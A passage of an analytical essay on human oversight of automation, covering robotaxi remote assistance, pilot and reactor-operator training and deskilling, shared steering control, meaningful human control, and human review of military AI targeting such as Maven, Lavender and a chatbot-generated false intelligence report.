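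Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a whole region as blacked out. A Waymo manager told a city hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Swarm operators use the same remedy, giving one command to many machines. It suits a power cut like this one, in which hundreds of cars sent the same request, and should work much better than hiring more agents. However, one mistaken instruction could affect every car in the region, rather than only the one car whose request an agent is answering.

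An earthquake would be a harder test than the San Francisco outage, because one car might face a fallen wall, another a crowd in the road and a third a broken water main, and no single instruction would cover them all. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake.

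### Machines that cannot wait

The fan-out formula and queueing calculations apply to both drones and taxis because they depend only on how often machines need help and how long helping takes. The figure of 8 to 12 robots does not apply to taxis, because a taxi agent answers a narrow question in seconds, while a drone operator may have to plan a new route or fly the aircraft herself.

Waymo's staffing also relies on the cars being able to stop. The stops in San Francisco delayed an ambulance, but the waiting cars did not crash, and as in the example with 30 vehicles, each stopped car reduced the number sending requests. This limited the harm from a bad estimate of the workload. A company can reduce the harm further by having cars wait at the kerb instead of in a junction, if they can get there without help.

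Military operators have less room for such mistakes, and an enemy may cause the surge on purpose. In the *FleetScape* trials, a drone that lost GPS needed about 38 seconds of manual control. If jamming cut off GPS for ten drones at once, the last would wait nearly 6 minutes for the operator. A small helicopter drone may be able to hover or land while it waits, if it can hold its position without GPS. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, perhaps towards a hill or out of friendly airspace. Before a commander assigns ten drones to one person, each drone needs a way to stay safe on its own for at least 6 minutes.

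## Training, crews and the loss of manual skill

Airlines and power plants select their operators, train them for a particular machine and have them work in crews that follow written procedures. A military commander can also choose and train a soldier before putting her in charge of ten drones. Carmakers have to sell to anyone with a licence, and most drivers have had no training in the automation and drive without a crew. If drivers struggle with automation because they lack this selection, training and support, the driving experiments are a poor guide to how professionals will cope.

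### The argument about aviation

Abbink wants drivers to share control with the automation instead of trading it. Airliners are an awkward case for him, because pilots and autopilots have traded control for decades and airlines have a very good safety record. He answers that trading control works in aviation only because airlines select pilots, train them extensively and pair them, because checklists and air traffic controllers support them, and because they usually have much more time than a driver. He adds that aviation still has trouble with pilots losing awareness and skill. Airliners continue to carry two pilots, although an aircraft took off, flew and landed automatically in 1947.

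De Winter replies that airlines automate because long-haul pilots could hardly hold a precise path by hand for hours, and because automation saves fuel and money. He considers driving an excellent candidate for automation because people die on the road from causes as banal as distraction or running a red light. He also cites Sheridan's observation that operators of high-speed trains and nuclear plants, although trained professionals, have to keep their hands off the controls in critical situations.

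De Winter's reasons explain why airlines want automation, but not why pilots cope with it, so they don't refute Abbink's claim. The trains and nuclear plants are a better objection, because they suggest that training doesn't help when operators have too little time. Another weakness in Abbink's claim is that pilots differ from drivers in selection, training, crew, procedures and time all at once, so aviation's record can't show which of these matters most. This matters to carmakers because they could train drivers but can't give each of them a co-pilot.

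### Taking the differences one by one

Time is the easiest difference to test, and it clearly matters. Gold's drivers manoeuvred less violently with 7 seconds' warning than with 5.

The benefit of training seems to depend on whether people practise or only listen. Drivers in Volvo's experiment crashed about as often after a classroom session as after reading a manual, but drivers in other experiments took over faster after practising once. They may have been faster partly because they expected another request, which would not help a driver months later.

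Procedures help mainly with faults that their writers foresaw. The Norwegian nuclear crews handled a stuck valve equally well at every level of automation, but they all had procedures to follow, so the experiment cannot show how they would have managed without them.

A second crew member helps most if she makes different mistakes from the first. If two pilots each miss one automation failure in ten, and their misses are independent, both miss one failure in 100. But if half of each pilot's misses happen because a display hides the failure from both of them, both miss about one in 19.

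Two pilots were at the controls in both 2009 airline crashes, near Buffalo and over the Atlantic, so a second pilot is not always enough to prevent an accident. But accident records leave out the flights that a second pilot saved. A chain of command can also pass a mistake down instead of catching it, as when the Patriot officer ordered his launchers made ready. The Norwegian crews always worked in threes, so their results cannot show how much a crew adds over one trained operator.

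Selection is even harder to isolate, because the people whom an airline selects are also the people it trains.

### Students at a reactor's controls

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needed more data on how people would work with new control-room designs, but operating crews are expensive and difficult to recruit. It therefore put untrained university students in a control room to find out whether they could stand in for crews. Such a test can also show what training contributes.

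Hughes, D’Agostino and colleagues (2023) describe in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 1* how they adapted the job for students. The students did three kinds of task: checking once that an instrument or control was in the right state, watching a reading for changes, and finding a control and operating it. Watching for changes was always the hardest. The researchers left out tasks that require reasoning from knowledge of how the plant works, which students don't have. They also cut the number of controls on the panels by 43 per cent, according to Watkins, Grasso and colleagues in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*.

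*Novices as Models of Expert Operators* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 of these students with 18 expert operators on the same type of touchscreen simulator. The groups did not differ significantly in overall workload on a standard questionnaire, in heart-rate variability, or in the brain's electrical activity, oxygen level and blood flow. About six in ten people in each group reported a low workload. The operators did report less demand on their ability to judge positions, read quantities from displays and judge time by eye.

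Another 30 operators worked through a longer emergency procedure on a conventional panel. The first 18 operators' workload ratings were closer to the students' ratings than to those of this group. The equipment and the scenario may therefore affect workload more than expertise does, at least in simple tasks.

The similar ratings mainly show that the researchers succeeded in simplifying the work so that students would find it about as demanding as operators find theirs. They do not show that training makes little difference. With only 18 operators, the comparison would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about half the time, and it measured workload but not accuracy or the handling of failures.

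Error rates are a more direct test of training. *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) compared student and professional operators on Rancor, a simplified plant simulator. Twenty Korean nuclear engineering students made 6 errors in 1,370 indicator readings, while 20 licensed operators made none in 1,417. If both groups were equally error-prone, all six errors would fall to the students only about one time in 70. The evidence is weaker if one or two students made most of the errors. Both groups were right more than 99 per cent of the time, so routine readings leave little room for training to make a difference.

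In a reanalysis that the NRC published in 2025, students and operators both rated their workload lower than the physiological measures suggested, and both had to attempt some actions repeatedly. Hughes, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 3*, found that the questionnaire and some of the physiological measures agreed well enough to be useful with both students and former operators. They advised more caution with heart measurements when people talk and move about, as a crew does.

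In the facility's later experiments, participants worked with software that either waited for their consent or acted unless they objected, much like Patriot's two modes. Watkins and colleagues report that the second version led to faster responses in some tasks but did not consistently reduce workload. Participants who expected automation to be perfect had higher workload and more variable performance. Training could try to correct that expectation, though the experiments did not test this.

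Students seem adequate as test participants for finding an awkward control or a tiring display, but they are a poor substitute for an operator who has to work out why several readings contradict each other. The same probably applies to drivers, so a driving result about noticing a signal is more likely to hold for plant operators than one about understanding a failure.

### A skill left unused

Training may also wear off. Bainbridge expected operators who only monitor a process to lose some of the skill they need to take over, a loss researchers call deskilling. Her prediction is plausible, but almost nobody has tested it properly.

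A proper test would follow two similar groups for a long time, one that uses the automation and one that agrees to give it up. Each group would need about 64 people for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Few airlines would let 64 pilots fly by hand for a year or two. Drivers would be easier to study, because a carmaker could take a few hundred new cars, switch off automatic steering in half of them with the owners' consent, and later test how well all the owners steer.

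A much older experiment measured how long a similar skill lasts without practice. In 1958, Ammons and colleagues reported on 300 people who had learned to keep a model aeroplane level and pointing straight ahead while the apparatus disturbed it. Half practised for one hour and half for eight, and they returned after breaks ranging from one day to two years. Those who returned after one or two years performed worse than at the end of their practice, but recovered in about 15 minutes.

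That is reassuring for anyone who can warm up first. A pilot can spend 15 minutes in a simulator, and the plant operators Bainbridge described used to arrive at least 15 minutes early. A driver with 7 seconds to take over has less than 1 per cent of that time. A driver who uses automation on the motorway may still steer by hand in town, though, which probably makes the loss of skill slower than it was for Ammons's participants, who did not practise at all during the break.

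The result is also less reassuring for a plant than for a car. A 1987 review by Adams indicates that people forget procedures made up of separate steps more easily than continuous tasks such as steering. Much of a control-room operator's skill lies in such procedures, so a driving experiment could underestimate how much skill operators lose.

Studies of pilots address the loss of manual skill more directly, but researchers have not been able to assign how much pilots fly by hand. Casner and colleagues (2014) and Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) therefore provide only correlational evidence. A pilot who enjoys flying by hand may do it more often and also be better at it for reasons other than practice.

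In a 2016 simulator study, Haslbeck and Hoermann found that short-haul pilots had better manual control than long-haul pilots, presumably because long-haul pilots make fewer landings a year. But the two groups flew aircraft of different weight classes, which may handle differently. Such a comparison also can't easily distinguish pilots who have forgotten how to fly by hand from pilots who never had much practice.

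The evidence on skill loss in drivers is mostly anecdotal. Some Tesla owners told Nordhoff and colleagues that they felt uncomfortable or somewhat scared in a manual car after getting used to Autopilot. They may have lost skill, or they may only have lost confidence.

### Assistance that teaches

Abbink expects shared control to protect drivers' skill because they never stop steering. De Winter doubts this, citing research in which physically guiding people's movements often failed to help them learn those movements and sometimes hindered learning. A driver who always has help may learn to steer only with it. De Winter also thinks that switching between a guided wheel and an ordinary one could make things worse. Neither he nor Abbink has long-term evidence.

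In *Cyber Racing Coach*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether withdrawing the guidance gradually helps. They had 48 people steer a simulated car round a racetrack while software controlled the speed. Everyone drove 8 laps without help, then 25 training laps, and then, after a ten-minute break, another 8 laps without help. One group trained without assistance. A second trained with full assistance, which largely cancelled the force they put on the wheel. The third started with full assistance, which the software reduced as their scores allowed, and finished with at least two unassisted laps.

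The score, out of 100, combined speed with staying on the track.

| Training | Score before | Score after | Gain | Average lap time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 43.5 | 68.0 | 24.5 | 112.2 s |
| Full assistance | 39.2 | 63.4 | 24.2 | 111.9 s |
| Fading assistance | 49.6 | 86.8 | 37.2 | 108.8 s |

Drivers with fading assistance also finished every lap in the final test, while drivers in the other groups sometimes lost control. The fading-assistance group had started 6 to 10 points ahead, apparently by chance, so its gain is a fairer measure than its final score. That gain was still about 13 points larger than in the other groups.

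Drivers with full assistance improved as much as those who practised alone, although they had almost no influence on the car for 25 laps. This does not fit the idea that guidance prevents learning. They might have done even better if the assistance had ended less abruptly, since Shen and colleagues suspect that its sudden loss confused them. Such confusion cannot explain why drivers who practised alone did worse than the fading group, because nothing changed for them. A ten-minute break is far too short to show that the skill would last.

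Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, go further and choose which situations the learner practises. For each position and speed of the car, their software estimates how much better a learner does with help than alone. If the gap is small, the situation is either already easy or still too hard. If it is large, the learner has something to gain, so the software steers her towards that situation and then helps her less. With $\varphi$ as the gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the automation's share of the authority falls from $a$ to

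$$a' = a\,(1-\varphi)$$

If the automation normally has 80 per cent of the authority and $\varphi$ is 0.5, its share drops to 40 per cent.

They tested the method on 60 people in a driving simulator, half of them racing and half parallel parking. In each task, ten people practised with the new method, ten with ordinary command blending and ten alone. Racers who used the new method improved their unassisted lap times about five times as much as those who used blending. Those who practised alone improved their lap times even more, but they had more than twice as many collisions during practice, and their driving became less smooth and less like an expert's.

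In parking, the new method had a clear advantage mainly when the car started at an angle nobody had practised. In that case, the improvement was more than seven times as large as with blending. The ratio may be large only because blending taught people very little, and it is imprecise because each group had only ten people. During practice, people who used the new method had fewer collisions than those who practised alone, but people who used blending had even fewer.

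Srivastava and colleagues present their method as a way to reduce skill loss. Their participants, mostly university students, were learning an unfamiliar task in about an hour, so they had no long-held skill to lose. The experiment suggests that assistance can keep learners safe without stopping them from learning. It would take a much longer study to find out whether the method also protects an experienced driver's skill after years with automation.

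### Keeping in practice

Pilots can practise flying by hand on ordinary flights. In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration asked, but did not require, airlines to permit and encourage this when conditions allow, including for whole departures and arrivals from time to time. How much a pilot practises will depend on her airline and on how busy the flight is.

Nuclear operators cannot practise emergencies on a working reactor. Lin and colleagues recount that after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC changed its rules to require plants to have simulators for operating tests and requalification training. The NRC has also issued guidance on requalification examinations and programmes to keep operators proficient at plants licensed under Part 53 of its regulations. A simulator lets a crew practise a failure repeatedly without harming anyone and lets examiners identify operators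 who have fallen behind, but the crew can practise only the failures programmed into it.

Missile crews practise through drills, but these prepare them for an ambiguous radar track only if the system is sometimes wrong and the crew has to notice the error.

Unlike pilots, drivers normally pass a test once, often in a car without automation, and nobody checks later whether they can still take over. They could keep up their skill as pilots do, by taking manual control for part of each journey when the car prompts them, but they would be practising in traffic.

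Requiring drivers to practise manual driving could add crashes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people crash twice per million kilometres when driving by hand and once when using automation. If they had to do a tenth of their driving by hand, the average would rise from 1 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 crashes per million kilometres. To offset this increase, the practice would have to prevent 11 per cent of the crashes that happen during automated driving. If failed takeovers cause a fifth of those crashes, it would have to prevent more than half of the failed takeovers that end in a crash. Steering along a quiet road may not do that, because it gives the driver no practice in taking over suddenly when something has gone wrong.

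## Who has authority and who answers for the result

Practice does not help an operator if the system gives her no way to change the outcome, though the law may still hold her responsible for it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons took up this problem in the early 2010s and demanded "meaningful human control". They feared that a machine would choose whom to kill while a soldier took formal responsibility for a decision he had not really made. The idea has since spread to driving, because a Level 2 car does most of the steering and braking while its driver remains responsible.

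### Tracking and tracing

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) summarises two conditions for meaningful human control that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out in 2018. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the reasons of the relevant people. Under the tracing condition, responsibility for that behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and knows that others may hold them accountable for what it does.

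The first condition is hard to apply because somebody has to judge whose reasons count, as the hands-free Ford's crash in San Antonio shows. Everyone on the road had a reason to want the Ford to brake, but its cruise control ignored stationary vehicles at that speed because the engineers wanted to avoid false alarms. The car was therefore responding to a human reason, the engineers', but not to the driver's.

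Responsibility for the crash can be traced partly to the driver, who was looking at the screen after two warnings. He can hardly be held responsible for the speed cut-off, which the owner's manual did not mention. Ford's engineers understood the cut-off, so responsibility for that part of the crash can be traced to them.

For a weapon, the relevant reasons include the laws of war. These laws require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, as Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch explains in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*.

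Ukraine's Octopus drone destroys incoming Russian drones in the air without anyone having to approve each interception, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. If an officer switches on such a drone only in a zone she has closed to friendly aircraft, and she knows how well it tells targets apart, its attacks follow her reasons and she can answer for them. On this theory, the weapon is then under meaningful human control even though nobody approves the individual attacks. An operator who presses a button for every target without time to look at any does not have such control.

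The theory may be too permissive. If an army describes a commander's reasons broadly enough, for example as "destroying enemy forces", it could claim that almost any weapon responds to them.

### Measuring control in a driving simulator

George and colleagues tried to measure meaningful human control in a driving simulator. Their participants, 24 students and researchers in Delft aged 23 to 36, used a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. David Abbink, who favours shared control, was on the research team.

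Each run lasted about 100 seconds. The car drove at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic, and the driver, who had no pedals, had to overtake nine slower vehicles. After one manual run, each driver did four runs with haptic shared control and four with traded control, in random order. Under traded control, a light push on the wheel switched off the automatic steering, which returned gradually after the driver had stopped pushing for a second.

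Once in every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without alerting the driver, and only the driver could prevent a crash. The researchers had warned the drivers that the system might make such mistakes. After each run, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including ones about whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions, and whether they felt responsible.

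| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| First response to the failure | Earlier, by 1.33 standard deviations |
| Greatest force on the wheel | Lower, by 0.57 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer, by 0.35 |
| Number of interventions | Higher, by 1.37 |
| Opposing forces, steering reversals, smoothness, distance from the planned path | No clear difference |

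The first three results favour shared control, but the researchers had to detect a response differently in each mode, so part of the difference in timing may come from the detection method. The number of interventions has the same problem. Under shared control, the software counted an intervention whenever the driver began to steer against the automation, which happens often when both steer continuously.

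The researchers had also predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they rated the run, but they confirmed only one. Drivers felt better understood when they and the automation pushed against each other less. One chance result among 15 tests would not be surprising, but this link was strong enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

However, the car followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance and did not respond to people's reasons. A gentle steering wheel made people feel that it did, so the rating is a poor test of the tracking condition.

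The rating of control was misleading as well. Drivers who responded later to the failure reported more control, the opposite of the prediction. George and colleagues suggest that a late response needs a larger correction, which may make drivers feel more in control. Some drivers also felt more responsible because they did not trust the system. A manufacturer could therefore raise drivers' sense of responsibility by making the automation worse. The researchers warn that designs which need more intervention may be less safe.

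The driving study presents its results as preliminary evidence for its method and does not claim that they generalise. Control rooms and weapons stations could use only some of its measures. It makes sense to measure how soon a person responds to a silent failure, and how close the failure comes to causing harm, for a reactor or a drone. Most control rooms have no equivalent of opposing forces on a steering wheel. Anyone could fill in the questionnaire, but a weapons crew could, like the drivers, give high ratings to a system that ignores what they want.

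### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses "moral crumple zone" to describe an operator who takes the blame for a system they could not really control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here a person protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Such blame can come from the public as well as from employers and courts. George and colleagues cite an experiment by Beckers and colleagues (2022) as a warning that outside observers may wrongly blame drivers of partially automated cars for accidents. They call for objective ways to assign responsibility. One could start with the time budget, meaning how long the driver had to respond. If most attentive drivers in the same situation could not have prevented the crash, it makes little sense to blame this driver for failing to prevent it, even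 if the law required her to supervise the car. She may still deserve blame for something else, such as drinking before the journey.

People can also blame the machine to protect the organisation. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). Some critics suspected Maven, the targeting software made by the US company Palantir.

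In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blame people for the strike. Military Times reports that preliminary findings suggest US Central Command built the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school. Lawmakers asked whether a person had verified the target.

If nobody verified the intelligence, the analyst nearest to the strike would be easy to blame, but someone also decided how many analysts there would be. Shanahan, a former military AI chief, considers it inexcusable for a command not to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He adds that targeting had withered as a career over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work. On his account, responsibility extends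 to people well above the analyst and goes back to years before the war.

### Approval in a hurry

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. According to Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in making those decisions. Someone can therefore always be held responsible, but the law does not ensure that the commander had the time or information to decide.

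Witnesses raised this problem at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, arguing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, because targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None spoke for the Pentagon, so the hearing was a better guide to the critics' case than to how strike staffs work.

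An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes the same worry in Ukraine, where software called Avengers searches drone and camera video and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets and decide which ones justify using scarce munitions. The worry is that this validation could become a formality if exhausted staff approve targets they cannot re-examine.

The answer depends on how many people do the checking, which the figure of 12,000 checks doesn't show. At five minutes each, the checks would take 1,000 hours, enough to fully occupy 25 people working 40 hours a week. At 30 seconds each, they would take 100 hours, or two and a half people. Five-minute checks could catch many mistakes, while 30-second checks would probably catch only obvious ones.

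In Gaza, checking seems to have been closer to the second arrangement. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system meant to identify members of Hamas, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. If they approved 1,000 of its suggestions without checking, they would approve up to 100 mistakes.

The record of the school was out of date before the war began, when there was more time to correct it. Haste alone therefore does not explain the strike, although US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and had little time to examine each one. Keating reports that Palantir has since changed Maven to review its underlying intelligence again before it makes recommendations. This may catch old records, but only if a newer source exists.

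### Advice about a target

Software that recommends a target and software that fires a weapon need different safeguards. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes a case that involved only advice. During the Iran war, personnel across the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response.

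Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays the account CNN's sources gave of the incident. An analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence and produced a false conclusion. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard report, and officers treated it like any other. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and stopped the operation.

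The account relies on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. The reporters could not establish what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

Keating considers the incident a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated information too readily. This may explain the analyst's mistake, but not the commanders'. They thought they were reading an ordinary intelligence report and had no particular reason to doubt it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out uncertainty. She said AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

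A rule that only people may fire weapons would have made no difference, because people were in charge at every step. Requiring another officer to approve the boarding might not have helped either, if that officer had read the same report. Checking where the report came from did work. If the report had labeled its conclusion as AI-produced and linked to the original intelligence, officers could have done this check before any aircraft took off.

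CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the services have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Briseño (2026) reports in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials a few days after CNN's report, concerned that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it.

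Human review can work when there is time for it. The best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to report an apparent American missile launch because he correctly believed the warning system was wrong. Defense One (2026) quotes a concern that AI may discourage experienced analysts from using the "gut feeling" they need to recognise rare exceptions. We can't judge how reliable gut feeling is from Petrov's case, since he is famous for having been right.

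### The case for acting without approval

When dozens of drones attack at once, people can die while interceptors wait for an operator's approval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 drones arrive within ten minutes and an operator needs 30 seconds to approve each interception. She can approve only 20, so the other 20 get through. If one in ten of those kills a person, two people die. If the interceptors didn't need approval, they would stop all 40 drones, but they would sometimes also attack a friendly helicopter and kill the two people on board.

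The table gives the expected deaths in one attack.

| Friendly helicopters attacked | No approval | Approval, operator catches every mistake | Approval, operator catches none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every 1,000 drones stopped | 0.08 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| 1 for every 25 drones stopped | 3.20 | 2.00 | 3.60 |

In the first row, where friendly aircraft are rarely at risk, requiring approval causes far more deaths than it could prevent. In the second row, approval saves lives only if the operator catches more than a quarter of the mistakes. In both rows, approving without checking is worse than requiring no approval, because it causes the delay without preventing any mistakes.

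An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief reaches a similar conclusion without numbers. It recommends requiring a person's approval only for slow, high-stakes decisions and letting supervised systems handle fast, high-volume defence. Boarding a Chinese ship clearly belongs in the first group, because a few hours' delay would have done little harm and the mistake could have started a war.

Emil Michael, a US defence undersecretary, made a similar argument to a Senate subcommittee in May 2026, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He said a space-based interceptor might have to destroy a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it releases decoys.

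The opinion piece also cites the danger to operators. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week. This danger is a strong reason to move operators away from the front, but a weaker reason to stop requiring their approval, because Ukraine also plans to let them control drones from anywhere in the country. The danger becomes a reason for autonomy when jamming cuts the connection.

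Most of these arguments apply to shooting down drones and missiles. An attack on a building or a group of people is different, because civilians may be present and the target is often still there an hour later. Even in air defence, an enemy could cause more mistakes by sending drones along friendly helicopters' routes. One of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster", and greater speed also gives people less time to notice that the idea is wrong.

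US Army Cyber Command, which defends and attacks computer networks, is giving AI agents autonomy one task at a time. Staff watch the agents do routine work, and a governance board decides whether an agent may continue unsupervised, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). For now, people oversee all of the agents' work. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said an agent could complete in two days work that took an analytics support officer six months.

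If that is accurate, checking becomes the bottleneck. Even if one officer could check the work in a tenth of the time a person would need to do it, checking two days of the agent's output would take about 18 days. The command would then have to check samples, hire more people or trust the agent. An advantage of the board's approach is that named people decide in advance what the agent may do alone. But an agent that does well on routine tasks under supervision may still fail in circumstances the board never saw.

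### What the rules require

Rules on human control can require that a person is present, or that she is able to change the outcome. US nuclear rules do both. Federal regulations require a licensed operator at the controls whenever a reactor is running. In its review guidance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also recommends testing a new control room by having crews handle realistic scenarios on a simulator. If a plant relies on manual action as a backup for its digital protection system, the NRC recommends an analysis, with evidence for the time estimates, showing that operators need less time than they have, which is the same condition that applies to takeovers.

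UN Regulation 157 requires Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is available. Sensors must confirm that she is in her seat and awake, using signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. They don't test whether she understands the traffic, but safety does not depend entirely on her because the car can stop automatically.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, including some that serve as safety components in electricity, gas and water supply. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the risk of trusting them too much, disregard their output and stop them. The article does not specify how much time people must have to do this or what share of errors they must catch. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, The National Law Review reported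 in July 2026. The act exempts purely military systems, and cars mostly come under separate vehicle rules.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and realistic testing before a weapon enters service. It does not require a person to approve every shot, and it permits systems that select and attack targets themselves under human supervision for urgent defence. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it does not apply to an analyst's chatbot.

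Michael told the senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing what adversaries can now do and the lessons of the Iran war. He expects the policy to change more often. An update could relax the requirements for fast defensive weapons, tighten them for targeting software, or do both.

| Rule | What it requires of the person | Does someone have to show that she can intervene in time? |
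|---|---|---|
| US nuclear rules and guidance | A licensed operator at the controls, and crews who can handle test scenarios | Yes, for the scenarios and manual actions covered |
| UN Regulation 157 | A driver who is in her seat and awake | No, but the car must stop without her |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Someone able to understand, override and stop the system | The design must allow it, but the article sets no time or success rate |
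| US Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators who can exercise judgement | In part, through realistic tests of the weapon, but with no minimum decision time |

A military staff could borrow the nuclear approach. During an exercise run at the pace of a real campaign, trainers could put 20 outdated records into a list of targets and count how many the staff find before the simulated strikes. If the staff found 12, the commander would know that approval was letting many errors through. If they found all 20, the true detection rate could still be as low as 86 per cent, and staff who know they are in an exercise may check more carefully than they would in war. The exercise would still give the commander some evidence of how reliably the staff catch errors before approving targets.
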